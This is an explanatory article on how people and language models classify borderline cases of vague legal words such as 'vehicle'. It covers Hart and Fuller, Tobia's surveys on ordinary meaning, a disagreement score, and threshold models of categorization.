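# How people and language models classify borderline cases of vague legal and moral concepts

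## What makes a case borderline, and how disagreement is measured

A borderline case of a word is one to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when all the facts are known. Law and morality produce many such cases because their rules rely on general words such as "vehicle", "reasonable", "consent", "cause" and "harm". People who agree on every fact still disagree about whether a bicycle is a vehicle, or whether a yes obtained by a lie counts as consent. Researchers in experimental jurisprudence study how people decide by inventing cases, putting them to lawyers or members of the public, and counting the answers. More recently, they have put the same cases to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text piece by piece by estimating what is likely to come next. The interest is partly practical, since at least one American federal judge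 has asked such models what a disputed legal word ordinarily means, and AI companies write the rules for their own systems in ordinary words.

### The car, the roller skates and the truck

The standard example in legal philosophy comes from H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), which imagines a law that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The law plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thought that for words to communicate anything, each must have some standard instance that nobody doubts, a "core of settled meaning". Around the core is a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instance and lack others.

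Logic cannot settle cases in the penumbra, because deducing that the rule bans roller skates requires the premise that roller skates are vehicles, which is what is in dispute. Someone has to choose and take responsibility for the choice. Hart complained of judges who hide this choice from themselves or others. For example, suppose a law forbids taking a stolen "vehicle" across state lines, and the thief took an aeroplane. A judge can pick out a few features of an ordinary car (it runs on land, it carries a person, it moves under its own power) and present the result as simply the word's meaning.

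The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the core depends on what the rule is for. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park, and other citizens who think it an eyesore and invoke the no-vehicles rule. He asked whether the truck falls in the core or the penumbra. As Schauer (2008) points out in *Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller had little quarrel with the idea of a penumbra. He chose a truck, which is a vehicle in ordinary speech, to attack the idea that language alone fixes a core. On his account, purpose also plays a part in easy cases, even though it seems not to. A noisy car has to stay out whether the rule protects quiet or pedestrian safety, so nobody stops to ask which.

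Fuller's other example is a statute that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. One man, waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, sits upright and snores gently. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Although only the first man slept, Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second and released the first would have failed in fidelity to law. He clearly expected the answer to be no.

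The two philosophers' examples can divide people for different reasons. People disagree about a bicycle because the boundary of "vehicle" is unclear. They can disagree about the memorial truck even when they all agree that it is a vehicle, because the rule's wording and purpose support opposite verdicts. A survey whose only question is "does this break the rule?" records the same split in both cases, so experimenters often ask separately about the word, the purpose and the verdict.

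### Vagueness, ambiguity and open texture

Words can leave a case undecided in several ways, and writers on the subject do not use the labels consistently.

A word is vague when it has a single meaning but no sharp boundary. The standard example is "tall". In Égré's *Vagueness* (2026), it is unclear whether a man of 180 cm counts as tall, and measuring him again would not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes such cases from those a further test could settle, such as a boy who looks as if he might be obese but whose mother can calculate his body mass index. Égré models the vagueness of "tall" as an uncertain threshold. If the threshold varies around 180 cm along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a man of 180 cm counts as tall half the time, a man of 185 cm about 84% of the time and a man of 175 cm about 16%. Most legal words are more complicated,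 because people can also disagree about which features matter and how much weight each deserves. "Vehicle", for example, has no single scale like height.

A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "harmful", which may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A speaker can clear up the ambiguity by saying which she meant, but this doesn't clear up vagueness. If she meant emotional harm, it may still be unclear whether a particular insult caused any.

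Open texture is the possibility that a word's rules of use leave unforeseen cases undecided, however carefully somebody defined it. The term comes from a 1945 paper by the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes his example of gold at length. Suppose someone found a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it, but gave off a new kind of radiation. Past usage doesn't decide whether to call it gold, even though the word seems to have a precise definition. Shapiro and Roberts take an example closer to law, "mother", from a dictionary of philosophy. The word was clear enough until technology made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the pregnancy and a third to bring up the child.

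Waismann thought that more accurate rules could fix vagueness but not open texture. A rule can stipulate that a man is tall from 1.835 metres up, but nobody can write a clause for a difficulty that nobody has thought of. Some philosophers doubt that he distinguished the two correctly. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects to his treating open texture as the mere possibility of vagueness and to his describing vagueness as a fluctuating use of a word. Despite this objection, the practical difference remains for legislators, who can remove a known unclear boundary with a numerical cut-off but must leave unforeseen cases to whoever applies the rule later.

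### Putting the question to people and to models

The basic tool is the vignette, a short invented story followed by a question. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) used 138 vignettes that Waldon and colleagues had written about insurance claims. In one, Steve's car policy covers damage to the car and to accessories in or on it, and a minor accident breaks his GPS unit. Is he covered? More than 1,300 American native speakers of English had answered yes, no or can't decide, about 30 for each story. The share who answered yes shows how the public classifies the case. To find out why, a researcher writes two versions of a story that differ in one detail, gives them to different random groups, and attributes any difference in the groups' answers to that detail.

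Measuring a model's verdict is less straightforward. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software then picks one. The most direct method is to read the probabilities for the first word of the answer. Purushothama and colleagues ended their questions with a cue that made the model begin with yes or no, added up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES", did the same for no, and took the difference. They warn against reading the result as confidence, because it measures how likely the model is to produce a certain word, and the range of values differs between models. Across the 138 stories, GPT-4's values ranged from 0 to 1, while those of a small model from the French company Mistral stayed between roughly 0.2 and 0.6. They also put each question in nine wordings ("is John covered?", "is John not covered?", "do you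 disagree that John is covered?"), since a usable verdict should stay the same when the wording changes.

Some developers don't disclose these probabilities, and when a model reasons at length before answering, its first word doesn't indicate its answer. In either case, researchers ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models (2025)* did this for models whose probabilities were not disclosed. A setting called temperature controls how random the output is. At 0, the model always produces its most probable next word. At 1, it draws words in proportion to its own probabilities, so for a one-word answer, the share of responses giving that answer estimates the same probability that the direct method reads off.

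Neither method produces much variety. In that commonsense study, most models gave "yes" a probability close to 0 or 1. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with human data from 258 psychology experiments. It ran every question ten times per model and found the answers sharply peaked.

Persona simulation tries to restore variety by asking one model to answer in the role of many different people. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to generate opposed pairs of people, such as a university administrator and a student activist, and a lighter model, Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature 1, to give a verdict as each of them. In early trials the verdicts still fell in a narrow range, so the team had the model write a short paragraph on each person's values and concerns before judging the case.

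Researchers can also ask the model directly what share of people would say yes, instead of simulating a crowd. Wu and colleagues did this for their comparison of response spreads. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion (2025)* used the same method, citing earlier work in which such stated distributions outperformed both next-word probabilities and strings of sample answers. *BehaviorBench (2026)* also found, on nine behavioural tasks, that a model can often describe a population's answers better than it can imitate them one at a time.

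### A score for disagreement

Dong and colleagues also propose a number for how far a case divides people, which they designed for comparing alternative drafts of a policy. (They call the thing they measure "ambiguity", and mean by it any unclarity that leads to conflicting verdicts.) Let x be the probability that a given rater would say yes: 1 for a firm yes, 0 for a firm no, 0.5 for someone who cannot decide. Let p be the average of x over all the raters. Two verdicts drawn independently from the pool conflict with probability 2p(1−p), which is never more than one half. Doubling it gives a score that runs from 0 to 1:

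d = 4p(1−p)

The score d is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when the pooled verdict is evenly split. It falls slowly as the majority grows. A four-to-one majority still gives 0.64, and a nine-to-one majority gives 0.36.

The useful property of d is that it splits exactly into two parts:

d = [mean of 4x(1−x) over the raters] + [4 × variance of x across the raters]

The mean of x(1−x) equals p minus the mean of x², and the variance of x equals the mean of x² minus p². Their sum is p − p², or p(1−p), and multiplying by 4 gives d. The mean of x(1−x) reflects disagreement within each person, who might answer either way, and the variance reflects disagreement between people.

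Suppose x is each rater's probability of answering yes, and ten raters have a mean probability of p = 0.5. If five firmly say yes and five firmly say no, every x is 0 or 1, so x(1−x) is 0 for each rater and the within-person part is 0. Each x is 0.5 from the mean, so the variance is 0.25. This equals p(1−p), which makes the between-person part 1. If all ten are undecided instead, every x is 0.5 and the variance is 0. Then x(1−x) is 0.25 for each rater, and the within-person part is 1.

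| Ten raters, p = 0.5 | Within-person part | Between-person part | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five firm yeses, five firm noes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten undecided | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Four firm yeses, four firm noes, two undecided | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

If the ten were judges, a defendant who knew which judge had the case could predict the outcome with the first panel but not with the second. The remedies probably differ too. Dong and colleagues cite a study by Chen and Zhang in which extra context reduced individuals' uncertainty and deliberation reduced the divergence between them, while using a single remedy for both tended to trade one off against the other.

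All this depends on measuring x, which most surveys do not do. If each participant gives one forced yes or no, every x is recorded as 0 or 1, and guesses cannot be distinguished from firm judgments. Dong and colleagues instead ask each rater whether a policy permits the case and, separately, whether it prohibits the case. They average the first answer with the reverse of the second, so a rater who says no to both ends up at 0.5. Their example is a classroom policy against using AI for homework and a student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course material. A weakness of this method, which the example illustrates, is that a rater may end up at 0.5 because the policy never mentions the situation, which is different from finding its words unclear. Asking both questions at one sitting also cannot show whether today's firm yes would be a firm no next month, which requires asking the same person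 again.

### Majority, spread and reasons

A model can match human raters on their majority verdict, the spread of their verdicts, or the reasons for either, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement? (2025)* compared repeated sampling with stated distributions in 120 controlled settings. Sampling was better at predicting the majority label, but stated distributions were better at predicting how far people disagreed. A team that tunes its method to predict the majority may therefore choose one that is worse at predicting the spread.

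Wu and colleagues score average judgments and the spread of judgments separately. On text experiments, the best model's average judgments had a squared correlation of 0.59 with the human averages, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. They measured differences in spread with a distance that runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. The best model came within 0.10 of the human distribution, and two halves of the human sample were 0.05 apart. The experiments cover many kinds of everyday reasoning, from physics to blame, and the models date from April 2024 to April 2026. A model can also match majority judgments well without showing that anyone disagreed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model returns just one reading of a word that has several legitimate ones.

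A model that says yes on half its runs behaves like a single undecided rater, and that rate can't be used to distinguish ten undecided people from two opposing groups of five. A stated "50% would say yes" has the same limitation. Persona simulation does give an x for each rater, and therefore both parts of d, but the raters are invented by a model. Reasons are harder to determine, because even the correct split doesn't show why each person answered as they did. One person may allow the memorial truck into the park because a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, and another because the rule was only ever about traffic. If the patriots drove the truck around the park once a year, both might change their answers. If the truck stayed on its pedestal but the rule said "no trucks", perhaps only the first person would. A model that answers for the same reasons as these people should change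 its answers in the same cases.

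## Is a bicycle a vehicle? Surveys of ordinary meaning

Hart's stolen aeroplane comes from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the Supreme Court held that an aeroplane was not a "vehicle" under a criminal statute. An Iowa court said in 1973 that an aircraft was a vehicle. *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), by the law professor Kevin Tobia, lists other American disputes over whether boats and motorcycles are vehicles under an insurance policy, and whether a bicycle with an added motor is one under a plea agreement. Judges in such cases usually begin with the word's ordinary meaning, which is roughly what it would convey to ordinary speakers.

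Lee and Mouritsen, in *Judging Ordinary Meaning* (2018), give the usual reasons for starting with ordinary meaning. People need notice of what the law requires, and they plan around their understanding of it. Ordinary meaning should also lead different judges to the same result and keep them from replacing the legislature's choices with their own. Until recently, American courts deferred to government agencies on the meaning of many unclear statutes. The Supreme Court overturned that doctrine, and Martínez, in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, expects the tools for finding ordinary meaning to become more important as a result.

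The simplest way for a judge to decide what a word ordinarily means is to rely on intuition. Justice Antonin Scalia and his co-author Bryan Garner thought that "vehicle" in a park rule meant a "sizable wheeled conveyance", and that this left out bicycles. The law professor William Eskridge disagreed, saying in a passage quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that bicycles are "commonly considered vehicles". Both sides made a claim about how other people use the word.

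Dictionaries are less objective than they seem. They differ, and most list several senses of a word, so a judge can choose a definition that suits the result she wants. According to Gries, Slocum and Tobia (2024), in *Corpus-linguistic approaches to lexical statutory meaning*, the Supreme Court hardly cited dictionaries before 1987, but later research found them in as many as a third of its decisions on statutes.

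Lee, then a justice of the Utah Supreme Court, and Mouritsen proposed a third tool, the corpus, which is a large searchable collection of texts such as news stories and books. They looked up a word's collocates, the words that most often appear near it, and a random sample of the sentences that contain it. Sytsma describes their results for "vehicle" in *Ordinary Meaning and Consilience of Evidence*. The top collocates included "electric", "motor" and "traffic". Of 100 sampled sentences, 91 were about automobiles and none was about a bicycle or an aeroplane. A further search found a few texts that treated bicycles as vehicles, but none that treated aeroplanes that way.

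### Vehicles and "ailacs"

Tobia tested whether dictionaries and corpora lead people to the answers they would ordinarily give. For his first experiment, he recruited 206 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The concept group answered yes or no to questions such as "Is a car a vehicle?" for ten items: a vehicle, automobile, car, bus, truck, bicycle, aeroplane, ambulance, golf cart and toy car.

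The other two groups answered the same questions about an invented noun, "ailac", so that they could not rely on what they already knew about vehicles. The dictionary group read a definition of "vehicle" presented as the definition of "ailac": "a means of carrying or transporting something", or "an agent of transmission". The usage group saw about fifty words that often appear near "vehicle", and nine sentences from a news corpus with "vehicle" replaced by "ailac".

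Sytsma estimated the shares from Tobia's bar charts. In the concept group, more than 90% said that a car, a bus, a truck and a golf cart were vehicles. About 85% said the same of an ambulance, 75% of an aeroplane and 65% of a bicycle. Fewer than 25% said it of the toy car. The disagreement score d is about 0.91 for the bicycle and less than 0.36 for the golf cart.

Tobia later extended the list to 25 items and gave it to another 201 members of the public, and to law students and judges, whose answers were much like the public's. Clear majorities of the public accepted mopeds, helicopters and horse-drawn carriages as vehicles, and rejected skateboards, roller skates, crutches and pogo sticks. Slightly more than half accepted an electric wheelchair, and about 45% accepted a wooden canoe. A clear majority also accepted a truck like the one in Fuller's memorial, though Tobia described it as no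 longer working. This supports the suggestion that disputes over the memorial are mostly about the rule and its purpose. About 5% said that a car, or even "a vehicle," was not a vehicle, which suggests roughly how many people answered carelessly.

In the first experiment, the dictionary group's answers were fairly close to the concept group's. Most of the dictionary group accepted bicycles, aeroplanes and golf carts as vehicles. The usage group mostly rejected all three, and only half accepted a bus. On the longer list, the dictionary definition proved too broad, and a substantial share of the people using it accepted a zip line.

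### Broad definitions and typical examples

Tobia's explanation draws on prototype theory, a psychological account of categories on which some members are better examples than others. People recognise robins as birds faster than they recognise penguins as birds, and they name typical members more often when asked for examples. A dictionary definition has to cover the unusual members too, so it is very general, and anything that fits it counts as a member. A corpus records what people write about, which is mostly the typical members.

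His second experiment tested this idea. He recruited 101 people, of whom 82 passed a comprehension check, and taught them the difference between a typical member of a category and something that merely belongs to it. They then rated two statements about each of the original ten items on a scale from 1 to 7, for example "An airplane is a prototypical vehicle" and "An airplane is technically a vehicle". Tobia correlated the average ratings with the shares of yes answers in the first experiment:

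| Share saying yes in the first experiment | Correlation with "prototypically" | Correlation with "technically" |
|---|---|---|
| Usage group | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary group | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Concept group | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The pattern matches his prediction, although ten items are a weak test. The difference between the two correlations for the usage group was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.03; two-tailed p = 0.07). The last row may matter most for courts. People who were simply asked whether something is a vehicle gave answers that almost perfectly tracked what is *technically* a vehicle. A survey that asks only that question may therefore measure the broad sense of the word, while the people who live under a rule might read the word in its narrower sense.

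The fourth experiment tested whether these results hold for terms other than "vehicle". Tobia recruited 2,835 people and used ten terms: vehicle, carry, interpreter, labor, tangible object, weapon, animal, clothing, food and furniture. Each term had 25 items. The items for "labor" included factory work and preaching, and those for "tangible object" included a book and a fish. Tobia also changed the corpus, the dictionary and the invented word (now "krob"), and split the dictionary condition in two. One group read Merriam-Webster's first definition in full, and the other read it without any examples it included.

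The methods again gave different results, but this time the dictionary did not look broader than ordinary judgment. Across the ten terms, the odds of a yes were about twice as high in the concept group, who relied on their own understanding, as among readers of the full definition. Removing the examples from the definition raised the odds to about 1.5 times those of full-definition readers. Usage data again produced the fewest yeses. Dictionaries were broader than corpora in all of these experiments, but whether they are broader than ordinary speech seems to depend on the word and the definition.

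Tobia also worked out how often each tool misleads someone who relies on it alone. This requires a decision about how many people must agree before something falls within the ordinary meaning. If the cutoff is 50%, a bicycle counts as a vehicle, because about 65% of people say it is one, and anyone in the dictionary group who answered no made an error. If the cutoff is 75%, a bicycle does not count, and the people who answered yes made the error. He calculated the average error at three cutoffs:

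| Tool and terms (general public) | 50% cutoff | 75% cutoff | 90% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data, "vehicle" | 32.5% | 21.1% | 18.4% |
| Dictionary, "vehicle" | 33.8% | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| Usage data, ten terms | 41.9% | 39.1% | 39.5% |
| Full definition, ten terms | 34.2% | 36.4% | 41.3% |
| Definition without examples, ten terms | 35.1% | 46.9% | 47.6% |

For "vehicle", the two tools are about equally inaccurate at a 50% cutoff. At 90%, the usage data look far better, because the cutoff leaves only things that nearly everyone accepts as vehicles, and these tend to be typical ones. Which tool is more accurate therefore depends partly on the cutoff, and the survey results don't establish which cutoff is right. The figures also don't measure how often judges go wrong in practice, since a judge who looks up "vehicle" already knows English and has the rest of the statute in front of her.

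### When a use is missing from the texts

A word can apply to something even if a corpus never uses it that way. About three quarters of Tobia's participants said that an aeroplane is a vehicle, and he calls it the nonappearance fallacy to conclude otherwise from a corpus without flying "vehicles". People may not write about the thing often. Sytsma counted about 325,000 mentions of cars and automobiles in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, compared with 87,000 of planes and 52,000 of bicycles, so "vehicle" would appear more often near cars even if it applied equally to all three. Writers also have little reason to call a plane a vehicle when "plane" is shorter and more informative. Gries and colleagues give the example of the blue pitta, which is indisputably a bird although no text in the same corpus calls it one.

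They also show that the words that often appear with a noun can mislead us about its typical member. People rarely write "round wheel" because everyone knows that wheels are round, and they write "electric vehicle" because a typical vehicle isn't electric yet.

Sytsma doubts that the uses were missing. He searched the larger lists of results and found sentences such as "his bicycle is his only vehicle", and several calling aeroplanes vehicles. In about a quarter of an hour he found examples for nearly all the remaining items that most of Tobia's participants had accepted. The exception was the Second World War truck, a phrase that never occurs in the corpus, though he later found an old wartime jeep called a vehicle. Of the items that most people rejected, he found only the canoe and the drone called vehicles. He concludes that surveys and corpora agree if the searches are thorough. This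 is a fair correction, but a test that requires only one sentence is easy to pass. Writers often call a drone an "unmanned aerial vehicle", yet more than 80% of Tobia's participants said that a drone is not a vehicle.

Lee and Mouritsen, in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021), say that they never made the inference Tobia attributes to them. They say they had treated the missing aeroplanes as raising a question about what the word can mean, and Sytsma reads them the same way. They also object that Tobia gave his dictionary group an especially broad definition, although their own article had listed narrower ones, including one that meant an automobile. They add that he asked about the word on its own, without the rule in which it appears, and that he assumed the concept group's answers were the correct standard for judging the others, although surveys have well-known problems.

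The complaint about the definition has some force for "vehicle", but less for the fourth experiment, which used the first definition of each term from a different dictionary. Using "ailac" is also a limitation, because people who consult a corpus already know the word. Tobia measured what a reader could work out from the usage data alone. Lee and Mouritsen's best point is probably that a judge who gives up on corpora and dictionaries still has to decide what the word means, and will rely on her own intuition, which no one else can check.

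### Scoring a Segway

Gries and colleagues, who include Tobia, propose searching corpora for the features that make something a vehicle, instead of counting which things people call vehicles. Counting cannot help with something that did not exist when the legislature passed the law. Their example is a park rule from the 1950s and the Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter that came decades later.

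A feature is a good cue to a category if most members have it and most non-members don't. Suppose that all of 100 birds have beaks, and so do 2 of 100 other animals. Then 100 of the 102 beaked animals are birds, so a beaked animal has about a 98% chance of being a bird. For "vehicle", the team chose six features: wheels, an engine, an internal combustion engine, a steering wheel, the ability to carry people or goods, and a design meant for roads. Estimating by hand how good each cue is would mean labelling hundreds or thousands of sentences, so they used word embeddings instead. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers (here, 300) that a program learns from the words around it, so words used in similar surroundings get similar lists.

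They trained the program on American texts from 1950 to 1959 and measured how similar "vehicle" was to the words for each feature. The similarity became that feature's weight, w. Next they marked by hand whether each object has the feature (x = 1) or not (x = 0), and averaged over the six:

score = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆) / 6

A car and a truck have all six features and both score 0.367. The Segway scores 0.308, an aeroplane 0.259 and a forklift 0.230, while a table and a glove score 0. The Segway lacks only the combustion engine, so that feature's weight must be six times the difference between the Segway's score and the car's, or about 0.35.

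This avoids the problem of missing uses, since no 1950s text has to mention a Segway. But the researchers still make many of the decisions. They chose the six features and marked the Segway as having a steering wheel, although it has a handlebar, which raised its score. They also judged the ranking by whether it made sense to them, without comparing it with survey answers, and they call the result a proof of concept. The method ranks the Segway below a car and above an aeroplane, which three quarters of the public call a vehicle, but a court would still need to know what score makes something a vehicle.

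### Insurance claims and false consensus

Courts more often apply a whole clause than a single noun, so Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, asked people about insurance claims. They used the 138 stories that Purushothama and colleagues later gave to language models. The stories cover 25 common insurance terms and come in 46 sets of three. In one set, Tom's home policy covers "Wind Damage", defined as "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". The researchers expected most people to say he is covered when a strong wind damages his roof, and not covered when his phone startles him on a windy day and he drops a toolbox on it. In the disputed version, the wind drives waves from a lake into the house. The definition gives an exact speed, but whether Tom can claim depends on whether "from" includes damage that the wind causes by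 way of the water.

Each of the study's 1,380 participants judged one clear case of coverage, one clear case of no coverage and one disputed case, all from different sets. When the researchers thought a claim was clearly covered, 89% of participants agreed, but only 72% agreed when the researchers thought it was clearly not covered. Participants seem to have favoured paying the policyholder, though an earlier study had found no such tendency. Some of the disputed cases did not divide people evenly, and for a few sets, including one on identity theft, the answers to all three versions were nearly indistinguishable. The researchers concluded that they had probably overestimated how many people would share their readings.

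Their participants did the same. After each judgment, they estimated how many of 100 people would give the same answer. On the disputed stories, these estimates were too high by 15 points on average. People expected more agreement where there was more, but when actual agreement rose by ten points, the average estimate rose by only about two. People who answered yes also expected about ten points more agreement than people who answered no. On some stories with broad agreement, people slightly underestimated it.

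Psychologists call this tendency false consensus bias. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson had found it in 2008 among judges and members of the public, though their study used only four disputed stories about two insurance terms. The bias matters because several legal doctrines apply only when a text is unclear. For example, courts read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and under the rule of lenity they read an unclear criminal law in favour of the defendant. A judge who wrongly believes that nearly everyone shares her reading will call the text clear, and the policyholder or defendant will lose the protection of these doctrines.

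### What a 60 to 40 split tells a court

Suppose a court commissions a survey and 60% of respondents say that a bicycle is a vehicle. If only 30 people answered, as with each of the insurance stories, the 95% margin of error is about 17 points either way, so the true share could be below half. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes roughly 90 respondents, and reducing it to 5 takes roughly 370.

With enough respondents, this result is good evidence that the meaning is not plain, since two people picked at random would give different answers 48% of the time. In a criminal case, such a split would also suggest that many people had no clear warning that the law covered their conduct. A judge can't reliably learn this from her own sense of the language, because people estimate agreement poorly.

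A 60–40 split is weak evidence for choosing the majority's reading. Tobia notes that some scholars would require a supermajority of 60% or 67%, and a bicycle at 60% would just meet the first threshold and fail the second. The split also doesn't show whether the 40% firmly disagree or found the question hard, or whether the 60% think a bicycle is the kind of thing the rule is about or only that it is technically a vehicle.

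People's answers can also change when the word appears in a rule. Tobia ran another version of his survey in which a town bans vehicles from its park, and asked which of the ten items people could still bring in. Sytsma reports that most of the results were similar to those for the word alone, except for the bicycle. About 65% had called it a vehicle, but slightly fewer than half thought the ban applied to it.

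## Why the same person gives different answers

Tobia asked each person about bicycles only once, but McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 Princeton students the same 540 questions twice, about a month apart. Each question asked whether an item belonged in a category, such as "apple" in "fruit". Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category.

The students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about whether bookends are furniture, and many changed their minds between sessions. Across the whole list, 12% of answers changed, compared with 22% for moderately typical items.

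*A probabilistic threshold model* (Verheyen, Hampton and Storms, 2010) uses the example of a parachute, one of the original items. When students were asked whether it is a vehicle, 52% said yes and 48% said no, and 30% changed their answer between sessions. We can use these numbers to split the disagreement score into a within-person part and a part due to stable differences between people. If a person says yes with probability x each time, two of their answers differ with probability 2x(1−x), which is half of that person's contribution to the within-person part. Doubling 30% therefore gives a within-person part of about 0.6. The total score for a 52–48 split is almost exactly 1, so about 0.4 remains for stable differences between people. With 30 students this is a rough estimate, and the within-person part may be too low because some students may have remembered and repeated their first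 answer. Still, more than half of the apparent disagreement about the parachute seems to come from people who could have answered either way.

### A bar and some noise

The usual explanation is a threshold model. It uses the same arithmetic as Égré's uncertain threshold for "tall", but replaces height with how well an item fits the category.

Each item has a degree of fit, s. A parachute carries people, as vehicles do, but has no wheels or engine, so its s is middling. Each person has a cut-off, c, the fit she requires before she says yes. On any given occasion a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, raises or lowers the fit she perceives. She says yes if the result is above c. The chance of a yes is therefore

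P(yes) = Φ((s − c)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

A person with cut-off c = 0.5 and noise σ = 0.2 says yes to an item with s = 0.6 about 69% of the time, because the item is half a standard deviation above her cut-off and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69. If she answers twice and the noise is independent each time, her answers differ with probability 2 × 0.69 × 0.31, or about 43%. An item with s = 0.9 is two standard deviations above the cut-off, so she says yes about 98% of the time and her two answers differ only about 4% of the time. She therefore looks much less reliable on the first item, even though her cut-off and noise are the same for both.

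In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton reanalysed the 1978 data and found the S-shaped curve the model predicts, with some systematic departures. He traced some of these to unfamiliar items and to associations that affect how typical an item seems but not whether it belongs to the category.

Averages can hide people who don't follow the curve, so Verheyen and colleagues tested the model on individual answers. They asked 250 students at Leuven to sort 24 items in each of eight categories, and estimated a fit for every item and a cut-off for every student. They used a logistic curve instead of the bell curve, which makes little difference to the shape. The estimated fits correlated at 0.94 or more with typicality ratings from 40 other students. Students who were strict about one category tended to be only slightly stricter about others, and the highest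 correlation, between furniture and tools, was 0.34.

The model does less well at predicting changes of mind. For items of middling typicality, it implies that people depart from their own more likely answer 26% of the time. The researchers compared this with the 22% of answers that changed in 1978, but the two figures measure different things. Someone who says yes 77% of the time departs from her usual answer 23% of the time, but two of her answers differ 35% of the time. A departure rate of 26% implies that between 26% and 38% of answers should change, depending on how the rate varies between people. An earlier study with the same items found that about 18% did. Memory could explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that the model has only one scale of fit, so any answer the scale can't explain counts as noise, including a firm but unusual opinion.

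### Different bars and different features

Suppose everyone thinks a sport is something physically demanding, and people differ only in how demanding it has to be. Their lists of sports will then fit inside one another. A strict person accepts tennis, a less strict one accepts tennis and hiking, and a lenient one also accepts darts. Except by mistake, nobody accepts darts but rejects hiking. People who consistently do so are probably judging by a different feature, such as whether the activity has rules and a winner. In the model's terms, disagreement over how demanding a sport must be is about c, and disagreement over which feature matters is about s.

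Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, used this to reanalyse the answers of the 250 Leuven students. Their program looked for groups of students who ranked the items differently, with no advance information about who belonged to which group or what criteria each group used. For fruits, vegetables and furniture, one group was enough, so different cut-offs explained the disagreement. The other five categories needed two or three groups. On sports, the students divided almost in half over cases such as hiking and darts. On fish, 79% ranked whales above oysters, and the rest did the reverse. Even so, the two groups' rankings of sports correlated at about 0.9, which helps explain why people can talk about sport for years without noticing that they mean slightly different things by it.

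In *Age-related degree and criteria differences in semantic categorization*, Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms (2019) analysed answers from 1,868 adults and found that older people ranked items differently from younger people and set a lower threshold for counting an item as a member of a category.

One person can also switch which features they use to classify things. Someone might think of "fish" as a zoologist would one month and as a restaurant customer would the next. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, had 60 students classify 132 items twice, a month apart. On ordinary categories, 16% of answers changed. Only eight items, including goldfish, tennis and hammers, got the same answer from every student both times. The researchers also checked which group each student's answers resembled in each session, and 73% of students changed groups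 on at least one of six categories.

The 73% figure overstates how common this is. The researchers acknowledge that they chose categories already known to divide people by features, and each student had six chances to change group. Within a single category, 12% to 28% of the students who changed any answer also changed group. Most changes of mind look like ordinary noise or a shifting threshold.

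In a rule, a definition that lists the relevant features should help people who are considering different ones, but it does little for people who agree on the features and differ over how much is enough. The second group probably needs a number or an example near the threshold.

### The cases that came before

So far the model treats noise as random, but some of it depends on what a person has just seen. Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, showed people coloured squares that ran in small steps from green to blue, or from yellow to orange. People tended to drop the word they started with early, so those who started from green stopped saying "green" at shades that those who started from blue were already calling green. The effect appeared when people chose between two colour names and when they answered yes or no about one name, but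 not when they matched colours without naming them. This suggests that the order changed how they used the words rather than what they saw. Order also affects professional philosophers' verdicts on moral dilemmas.

A person's answers depend on the mix of cases they see as well as the order. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end throughout for one group, while for the other that share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the second group was calling some dots blue that it had said were not blue at the start. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, students stopped calling some dots blue that they had called blue earlier.

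Their last of seven experiments is the most relevant to law. The researchers wrote short proposals for studies on human volunteers, and members of the public rated on a seven-point scale whether each study should go ahead. A harmless proposal asked people to list cities they would like to visit. An ambiguous one gave people a plant that causes itching and told them it was a remedy for itching. Then 84 Harvard students, acting as members of an ethics board, each approved or rejected 240 proposals. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4% during the experiment. These students rejected more ambiguous proposals at the end than at the start, while the other half showed no such change.

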